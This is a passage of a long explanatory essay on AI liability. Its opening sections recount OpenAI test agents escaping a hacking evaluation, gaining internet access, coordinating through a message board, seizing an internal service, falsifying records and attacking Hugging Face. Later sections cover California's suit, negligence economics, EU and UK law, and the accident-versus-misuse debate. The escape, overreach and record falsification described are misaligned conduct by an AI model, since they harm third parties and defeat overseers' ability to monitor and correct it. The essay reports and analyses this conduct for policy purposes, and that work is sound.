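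OpenAI's technical report contains the best evidence on this question. The table combines it with OpenAI's shorter account.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One with an impossible task tried to reach the internet; others began leaving notes | No response reported |
| Late May | Gained internet access and shared the method | An internal team saw some of this |
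| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way out and rebuilt the message board | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |

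OpenAI had good reason to expect the agents to look for a way out, because agents had already found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software in June. OpenAI blocked it and restarted the tests within days. Its strongest defence is that the agents later escaped through other flaws of this kind, and it could not have known which route they would use.

The OpenAI technical report says that the staff who investigated the June warning recognised the improvised message board at the time, so that warning does not depend on hindsight. Some caution about hindsight is still fair, because strange behaviour is normal in a test of hacking, and the team that saw the message board in May was not the one handling the July outage. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the board's significance, but courts generally treat what employees learn at work as the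 company's knowledge.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of its board, wrote that the hack had been "just a matter of time". The LessWrong reader who recommended METR's report had expected ruthless behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals, but had not predicted details such as the recruiters.

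The number of agents also made an escape easier to foresee, because small chances add up over many agents. If 20,000 agents acted independently and each had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping (a figure made up for illustration), the chance that at least one would escape would be 86%. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. In the example, making each agent 100 times less likely to escape would lower the 86% to 2%. The real agents were not independent, which made matters worse because one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

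OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards because refusals would have kept the tests from measuring how well the models could hack. That was a good reason to disable refusals, but not to leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored, since monitoring need not lower test scores. OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

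### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also describes the models as unpredictable, which is consistent if the kind of harm was foreseeable but the details were not.

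The complaint's first legal claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the public shares. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

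The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert on 19 July prompted the investigation, and that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents had been out of OpenAI's control for more than a week by then.

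California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. Even so, the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

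OpenAI says California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, pointed to the company's detailed reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot" involving actions "that no human directed", and conceded that it should never have happened.

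The first part of this answer may hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too. It may also help OpenAI, which could argue that its precautions were no worse than its rivals'. But a whole industry can be careless, and few companies had warnings as specific as those OpenAI received in June. OpenAI's later improvements show that it took the attack seriously, but not whether it was careful enough beforehand.

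No court has yet decided who is responsible. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), so other cases may follow.

### Whether it was ordinary negligence

Perhaps OpenAI simply ran a dangerous test carelessly, and the agents' behaviour is a distraction from that. A laboratory that lets a virus escape is responsible even if nobody directed its spread. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes roughly this view of the security lessons, which it says predate the incident. Andrew Chipman, a security consultant, said in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the public internet.

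A commentary in Lawfare notes that OpenAI's first disclosure did not present the event as negligence or a badly configured test. Calling the event unprecedented draws attention away from OpenAI's choices. It can shift blame from people to a machine, the opposite of what happens in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Existing negligence law seems adequate for assigning most of the blame here. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that suits would probably depend on whether the lab took precautions against foreseeable harm, and that further incidents would make it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable. A court also doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to find fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

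The law also has a precedent for workers who choose how to do their jobs. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee who departs from the assigned job. An employer usually pays for harm a delivery driver causes by speeding to finish a round, but may not if the driver has gone off to visit a friend. Most of OpenAI's agents were closer to the speeding driver, because they were still trying to pass the test. The comparison fits less well for those that abandoned their tasks to help the group.

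Negligence law would be less useful if a developer's agents had escaped despite every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, a victim should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further and would treat advanced AI like other exceptionally dangerous activities, for which the law can require payment for harm regardless of how much care was taken. Neither change seems necessary to blame OpenAI for the July incident, given what its staff had already seen.

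The virus comparison also has a weakness, because the agents looked for gaps in precautions and interfered with the records that investigators would read, which a virus does not do. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained entries the agents had falsified, though the examples it found were small experiments. Shah and colleagues expected standard safety engineering to work well against AI mistakes when there is no adversary, but these agents behaved much like an adversary.

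The ordinary-negligence reply is mostly right about blame, but it leaves out part of what prevention requires. Since July, OpenAI has isolated its tests more tightly and required monitoring of agents' reasoning, as a careful laboratory might with any dangerous experiment. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, because better containment alone would not make them less inclined to look for a way out.

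## How liability law divides responsibility

OpenAI developed, deployed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so only it could have stopped them. More often, several parties could each have prevented a harm, and the law has to decide which of them pays. That decision also affects how careful each will be next time.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The most common rule is negligence, under which people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand turned reasonable care into a comparison. Skipping a precaution is negligent if:

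cost of the precaution < expected harm it would have prevented

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it even if she was careful. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should have to pay for it. In an invented example, an AI system has an expected harm of 100 if nobody acts. The developer can remove 80 of that harm with a fix that costs 30. The operator can remove 60 by watching the system closely, which costs 50.

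| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Harm remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Operator only | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Developer only | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 0 to 20 | 80 to 100 |

The best outcome is for the developer to make the fix and the operator to forgo vigilance, which would then cost 50 and prevent only 20 of harm. If the developer does nothing, vigilance is worth its cost. If neither acts, a court using Hand's formula could find both careless, as the jury in *Benavides* did when it divided the blame between Tesla and the driver.

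If the law made only the operator pay, she would spend 50 on vigilance unless she could strike a deal with the developer. She would gain by paying anything below 70 for the fix, and the developer would gain by charging anything above 30. A hospital can negotiate such a deal when it buys diagnostic software, but Elaine Herzberg could not have paid Uber to keep a second employee in its test car. The choice of liability rule therefore matters most when the victim is a stranger to the company.

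In this example, the developer makes the fix under both negligence and strict liability. The remaining 20 of harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability, which affects whether the developer sells the system at all. If the system is worth 40 more to its users than it costs to make without the fix, a developer liable only for negligence will spend 30 on the fix and sell the system. Society loses 10, because the fix and the remaining harm total 50. A strictly liable developer would not sell the system, because it would bear the full 50 itself.

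### Unforeseen uses and unpayable damages

The example assumes that the developer knows what people will use the system for. If the fix works only for uses the developer foresaw, the total cost when only the developer acts is:

30 + 100 − (80 × chance that the developer foresaw the use)

With an even chance, this comes to 90, the same as when only the operator acts. If the chance is lower, it costs less to have the operator act, since she knows what she is doing with the system. This is the main economic argument for making the deployers and operators of general-purpose models responsible for how they use them.

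But how much a developer foresees depends partly on how hard it looks. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of foreseeing the use, and could make sure it does by spending 10 on research. With the research, the total would be 60, well below 90. A negligence rule that excuses unforeseen harm gives the developer little reason to do the research unless courts also treat a failure to investigate as careless. Strict liability gives it a reason to do the research even if courts don't.

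A different problem arises when the damages exceed what the developer owns. An expected harm of 100 might be a 1% chance of a disaster costing 10,000. A developer with only 3,500 expects to pay 35 in damages without the fix and 7 with it. It would be spending 30 to save 28, so it has no financial reason to buy the fix, although the fix would spare everyone else far more. A strictly liable developer will pay for the fix only if it has at least 3,750.

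Negligence works slightly better here because a developer that makes the fix owes nothing, so it will spend the 30 to save the full 35. If the developer's assets are below 3,000, neither rule is enough. Lawmakers can then require insurance, as they do for motorists, or order the precaution directly. For a harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, direct regulation is the remaining option, because no company could pay for the full loss and no insurer would cover it.

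### Developers and deployers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act works mostly by requiring precautions and punishing companies that neglect them. It does not compensate victims. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or act as safety components in lifts and medical devices.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer (a "provider" in the Act) must test the system, document it, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also look for remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the draft law, describes this duty as a backup for dangers that the other requirements miss. The developer has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. In the European Commission's text, the definition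 of such misuse mentions other AI systems, so a developer can't assume that its product will operate alone.

The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system;
- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- check that any data it feeds the system are relevant and sufficiently representative;
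- suspend the system and alert the developer and the authorities if it appears dangerous;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The requirement for "support" is promising because a company that leaves one bored employee to supervise a machine for hours could be breaking the law, even if that employee is competent and free to intervene. The duty to check data would suit a case like the outdated record in Minab, but the Act exempts military systems.

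A deployer can also take on the developer's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, in place of the chatbot's original developer. This fits the economic example, since the employer knows about the new use and the original developer may not.

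The employer will still know much less than the original developer about how the chatbot works. The developer therefore has to share documentation, give technical access and disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then take on the developer's duties without knowing as much about the system. The exemption is a fair way to discourage uses the developer considers unsafe, but it also lets a developer avoid the easy precaution of explaining what can go wrong.

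These rules depend on knowing a system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this is harder to determine for general-purpose and agentic systems. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty because, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the Act itself does not settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. One test treats the result as a new model, with a new provider, if the modification used a third as much computation as the original training. Computation measures the effort behind a modification better than its danger. Betley's team made GPT-4o recommend violence by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which presumably took a tiny fraction of the computation OpenAI had used to train it.

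Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also confirmed that a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Developers therefore have a reason to release unfinished systems early and then avoid changing the design.

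The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are further along. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Within weeks, it began asking companies about their safety practices.

### A ban on a tool and its use

The Omnibus added a ban to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits "nudification" systems, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies different standards to developers and deployers.

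A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make such material. Lawmakers specifically excluded accidents and lawful uses of a badly protected system. The offence is misuse in the ordinary sense because it depends on what the deployer intended.

A developer may not sell a system intended for this purpose. The ban also covers a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that sells a general image editor can therefore break the law even if it never intended the editor to be used to undress people in photographs. Safeguards might include filters, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of abuse. Developers may still build the underlying ability to generate images.

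The ban makes both the developer and the person who asked for the image responsible for it. Under the common argument about controllable systems, only the person who asked would be responsible. Holding both responsible seems right because a developer can block a type of request once for all its users, while the police would have to find each user separately.

The ban on use has a large gap because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an AI tool at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply. For private users, the ban works mainly by making such tools unavailable.

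On the first day of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), published on 3 December. It is too soon to judge the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). But a fine means little to an anonymous website with no assets in Europe, the same problem as with a developer that cannot pay. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, also argues that lawmakers rushed the ban and still let companies export systems that are illegal within the EU.

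### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) governs compensation and replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date.

The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect injures someone, so the victim doesn't have to prove that any engineer was careless. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid this liability.

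She does have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The rule is therefore milder than true strict liability, and fairly close to the consumer-expectation test in *Benavides*. The directive makes proof easier in some cases. According to a summary from the European Parliament, a court can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its role in the harm, was likely. This could help a victim a great deal when even the developer of a model cannot explain its behaviour.

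Developers also generally escape liability if they can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence might have covered emergent misalignment before Betley's team discovered it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It excludes purely financial losses. A family may have a claim if a defective AI agent deletes their photographs, but they have none if the agent sends their savings to a swindler. ActuIA contrasts this with an October 2026 warning from the US bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

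This exclusion will matter more as people let agents shop and bank for them. Buyers can sometimes sue under their contract, but the company that sells the agent usually writes it. The directive would also have done little for Hugging Face, because it is a company rather than a consumer and was attacked mostly by a model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

### The liability law that Europe dropped

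To help with claims like these, the Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

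*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the withdrawal divided the European Parliament in October 2026. The Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

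The new product rules already cover an AI system that injures someone as a faulty charger might, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. She argued more convincingly that a law should also cover the testing and development of AI, where the product rules may not apply. Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. A fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities, so a business whose servers an AI agent has broken into would still have to sue under national law. That might be adequate in countries whose courts readily order companies to disclose evidence, but much less so elsewhere.

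The division partly crosses party lines. Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member from Kokalari's political group, among those who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc says that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain has gone further than the EU in deciding in advance who is responsible for self-driving cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. A company, usually the carmaker or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. It must show that it is of good repute and has enough money to meet its obligations, which partly addresses the problem of developers that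 cannot pay.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the authorities cannot prosecute her for it. She remains responsible for things like insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to with enough notice. If she ignores the signal, she loses her immunity when the notice period ends. The company can face fines or lose its authorisation, and managers can face prosecution if the company hides safety information.

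The 2024 Act mainly moves responsibility for driving offences. Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to pay the victim of a self-driving car first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This spares the victim from spending years in court arguing about the software's design, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did.

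This arrangement follows Calabresi's principle closely. A passenger who is legally allowed to look away cannot easily prevent a crash, while the company can improve every car at once. It also avoids creating a moral crumple zone, because the blame can no longer fall on the operator.

But the Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez or George McGee. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both relied on a person to watch the road, so neither would have qualified as self-driving, and ordinary driving law would still have applied to both people. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself, which is more relevant to Tesla. The British government said in 2025 it aimed to bring the full system into effect from the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

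### Google's false summaries

Google's search engine often answers a question with a summary written by AI. In June 2026, a court in Munich held the company liable for what these summaries contain. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

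Google did not want to publish falsehoods, and its users could have checked its AI summaries. Under the traditional rule about machines, a warning that a summary may contain mistakes would pass responsibility to the reader, as an operating manual does to a machine's user. That defence is weaker when the person harmed is not the reader. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Checking would protect his reputation only if everyone who saw the summary did it, whereas Google can correct the summary once for all readers.

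Schneier compares the ruling with a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software. His argument seems persuasive for statements a company publishes or promises it makes to customers, but it is less helpful in deciding whether the deployer should be able to recover its losses from the developer.

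Liability could cost Google a lot. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of summaries and multiplies this by more than 5 trillion searches a year, which gives about 16,000 false summaries a second. The true number is lower because not every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, liability for a tiny share of them might persuade Google to withdraw summaries on subjects where it cannot make them reliable, such as accusations of crime against named people. This would be somewhat less convenient for readers but would greatly benefit people like MacIsaac.

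### Proposals in the United States

The US has no national law on AI liability, so most claims, including California's suit against OpenAI, depend on state law. To change this, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They hoped this would encourage companies to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

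Rogue agents and misuse call for different rules. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, a court can convict the criminal and consider whether the developer should have made the attack harder. When agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack, as at Hugging Face, there may be no one who intended a crime. Serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness, so civil liability is likely to apply to such cases more often than criminal liability.

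The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The limit to third parties makes economic sense because customers, unlike strangers, can negotiate over price and precautions. Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". If an agent broke into a server to finish its task, the developer might argue that the break-in was not unintended because the agent was doing what its user wanted, even if it went too far.

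An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, uses product liability law instead. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be held liable as a developer, an approach similar to the EU's. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

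### Liability that rises with autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes making liability depend on three properties of an AI system: autonomy (acting without human direction), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing at or above the level of human experts). A system strong in all three would count as abnormally dangerous, like explosives. Its developers and operators would face strict liability, and a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

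Under Aguirre's proposal, ordinary fault-based law would generally still apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive. This group would include MegaSyn and a bank's fraud detector, but probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The law would thus treat a controllable narrow system as a tool and judge the people involved by the usual standards of care.

The economic example supports his point about autonomy. As a system acts faster and with less supervision, the operator's vigilance prevents less harm. If vigilance costs 50 but prevents only 30 of the 100 in harm, the operator has no worthwhile precaution to take, and making her pay would achieve little.

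Generality is a harder case because it makes the developer less able to foresee how people will use a system. By the earlier calculation, that is a reason to shift liability to the deployer, whereas Aguirre would increase the developer's. He can reply that if neither party has a precaution worth taking, the only way left to reduce harm is to release fewer such systems or restrict what they can do. Strict liability, unlike negligence, gives a developer a reason to consider this. The reply is most convincing for agents that act in ways nobody asked for. It is less convincing when a deployer knowingly uses a general-purpose model recklessly, because the developer would pay for a choice it could not control.

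Measuring the three properties would also be difficult. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe their models as narrow, and a general-purpose model restricted by an instruction can look narrow until someone removes the instruction. Aguirre partly anticipates this by asking what a system could do after modest modification. Under that test, many ordinary customer-service assistants might lose their protection, and the businesses that deploy them could face far more liability than the risk of answering questions about bank cards justifies.

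Another objection is that the amount of harm does not depend only on these properties. Knight Capital's trading program was narrow and had almost no intelligence, but it was dangerous because it had direct access to the market. A rule based on what a system is connected to and how quickly people can stop it would have covered Knight. Aguirre's rule would have left Knight under ordinary law, which was perhaps good enough in this case, since Knight bore most of the loss itself.

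A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has. Aguirre worries most about systems whose failure could kill millions of people, and even the richest developer could not cover such a loss, like the company with assets of 3,500 facing a loss of 10,000. He therefore proposes licences and legal limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, in addition to liability.

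## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sorts events by the same five questions, whereas Aguirre would sort AI systems by their properties and apply a different rule to each kind.

| Case | What had people told the system to do? | Did it do that? | Did anyone want the harm? | Who could have prevented it? | Whom did institutions hold responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False missile alarms, 1979–83 | Report missiles that sensors detected | No | No | Engineers and designers | US officials blamed parts and individual mistakes, in Sagan's view |
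| Flash crash, 2010 | Trade by fixed rules | Yes, as far as anyone knows | One trader wanted small price movements, not a crash | Exchanges and regulators, with an earlier pause | That trader, for fraud and spoofing |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fill customers' orders, then stop | No, though it ran its code as written | No | A technician, a second checker, managers | The firm |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Drive a mapped route | Partly | No | The operator, Uber's managers | The operator; Uber settled with the family |
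| Tesla Autopilot, 2019 | Steer while the driver watched the road | Disputed | No | The driver, Tesla | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%); Tesla has appealed |
| MegaSyn, 2021 | Find poisonous molecules | Yes | No, and nobody came to harm | The developer | Nobody |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, 2025 | Write insecure code | Yes, but it also recommended violence | No, and it stayed in the laboratory | Probably nobody at the time | Nobody |
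| School in Minab, 2026 | Organise data and rank targets | Apparently | Commanders meant to kill people at a naval base, not children | Commanders, keepers of the target record | Nobody so far |
| Google's false summaries, 2026 | Answer searches | Not reliably | No | Google | Google |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Pass a test using one specified flaw | No | No person did | OpenAI | California is suing OpenAI |
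| "Nudification" apps, 2026 | Make fake intimate images | Yes | Yes | Developers and users | EU law now bans both from doing this, except for private users |

Only the nudification apps are a straightforward case of misuse. Five other cases are plain accidents: the missile alarms, Knight, the two car crashes and Google's summaries. These proportions don't show how common misuse is, since a list drawn from police files would contain far more voice-cloning scams.

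The labels "misuse" and "accident" both apply in part to the flash crash, which involved some spoofing, and to Minab, where commanders meant to kill people other than those who died. They are not very useful for MegaSyn or the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which harmed nobody. The OpenAI agents' attack was an accident only in the broad sense that no person wanted it.

Whether a system worked as designed is a poor guide to who was held responsible, although the traditional rule about machines depends on that question. The jury in *Benavides* gave Tesla a third of the blame without deciding that the car had departed from its design. In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, but the operator was the only person convicted.

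The type of institution assigning blame seems to have mattered more. A criminal court has to find a particular person guilty or not guilty, while a civil jury can divide the blame by percentage and a regulator usually deals with the firm. Blame was also easier to assign when one organisation built, deployed and ran the system, as Knight, Google and OpenAI did, because no outside party shared it.

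### Whether "accident" hides the blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing risks this way at all. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thinks most of this risk is structural, like climate change, and expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation makes them account for the harm to others.

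Krueger's post argues that calling a disaster an "accident" absolves people who should have known better, even if they could not have predicted the particular failure. "Misuse" is no better, because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to treating the two words as the only choices.

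Several readers defended the term "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people blame one another for accidents all the time. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, he has had an accident and it is his own fault. Byrnes also noted that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned a lot of blame.

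Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's four-part division of risks, thought the word "structural" was more likely than "accident" to let people escape blame. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that people would then tell developers to be more careful without looking at the incentives that make them careless.

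Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was about somebody else. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

Byrnes and Bensinger both wanted to keep the distinction between intended and unintended harm. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would have to want it to, even after many explanations. The common argument about controllable systems includes a milder version of this mistake, the assumption that a system is nearly safe if it has no malicious user.

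The word "accident" does not seem to have changed who took the blame in any case in the table. The jury in *Benavides* awarded punitive damages over what everyone would call a car accident. Byrnes and Shah seem right that calling something an accident leaves plenty of room for blame.

Krueger is still right about the dichotomy between misuse and accident. Someone who looked only for wrongdoers and malfunctions in the flash crash would find Sarao but miss the feedback between programs that each followed a sensible rule. Shah's worry about the term "structural" also applies, because nobody was penalized for that feedback. The lack of penalties may be fair to the individual firms, but it gave them no reason to change.

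Which safeguards work also depends on intent. Having a second technician check the work could have prevented Knight's losses, but it would not stop a chemist who wants a nerve agent. Checking the chemist's credentials might, though a credential check would not have helped Knight.

Much of the dispute goes away with a finer scale. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows one from law, which depends on what people wanted and knew:

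- **Intent:** they wanted the harm, like someone who makes a fake nude to humiliate a classmate.
- **Oblique intent:** they wanted something else but knew the harm would come with it.
- **Recklessness:** they knew there was a chance of harm and went ahead. The punitive award suggests that the jury thought this of Tesla.
- **Negligence:** they should have known. Knight's managers probably belong here, and so do Uber's.
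- **Accident:** nobody could have expected them to know. Betley's team, which discovered emergent misalignment by chance, is the clearest example.

"Accident" has a much narrower meaning on this scale, close to how Krueger understands the word. But applying the scale requires evidence about what people knew, which may come out years later or not at all. Nine months after the strike on Minab, the public still can't tell whether the commanders were negligent or reckless. The broad sense of "accident" is useful while that evidence is missing, provided nobody takes it as a judgment about blame.

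### Whether misuse differs from misalignment

Other critics question the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, calls an outcome misuse if people wanted it and misalignment if the AI did. She describes a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive with it, and he will struggle without it. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles despite climate change.

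In Grace's story, the systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This looks like misalignment because the AI had a strange goal, and like misuse because people like Bob knowingly chose that goal. Lawmakers may also have left them that choice by accident.

Grace's example is a good argument against looking for a single culprit. However, Bob wants a successful firm and accepts a distant disaster as a consequence, so he is not a misuser in the sense of intending harm. He is legally closer to recklessness or oblique intent, depending on how sure he is that the disaster will follow. The risk is also structural, because the outcome would hardly change if Bob alone refused.

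Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He suggests abandoning the distinction, because people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to do something by itself. After that first instruction, the agent may behave just like one that chose the goal on its own.

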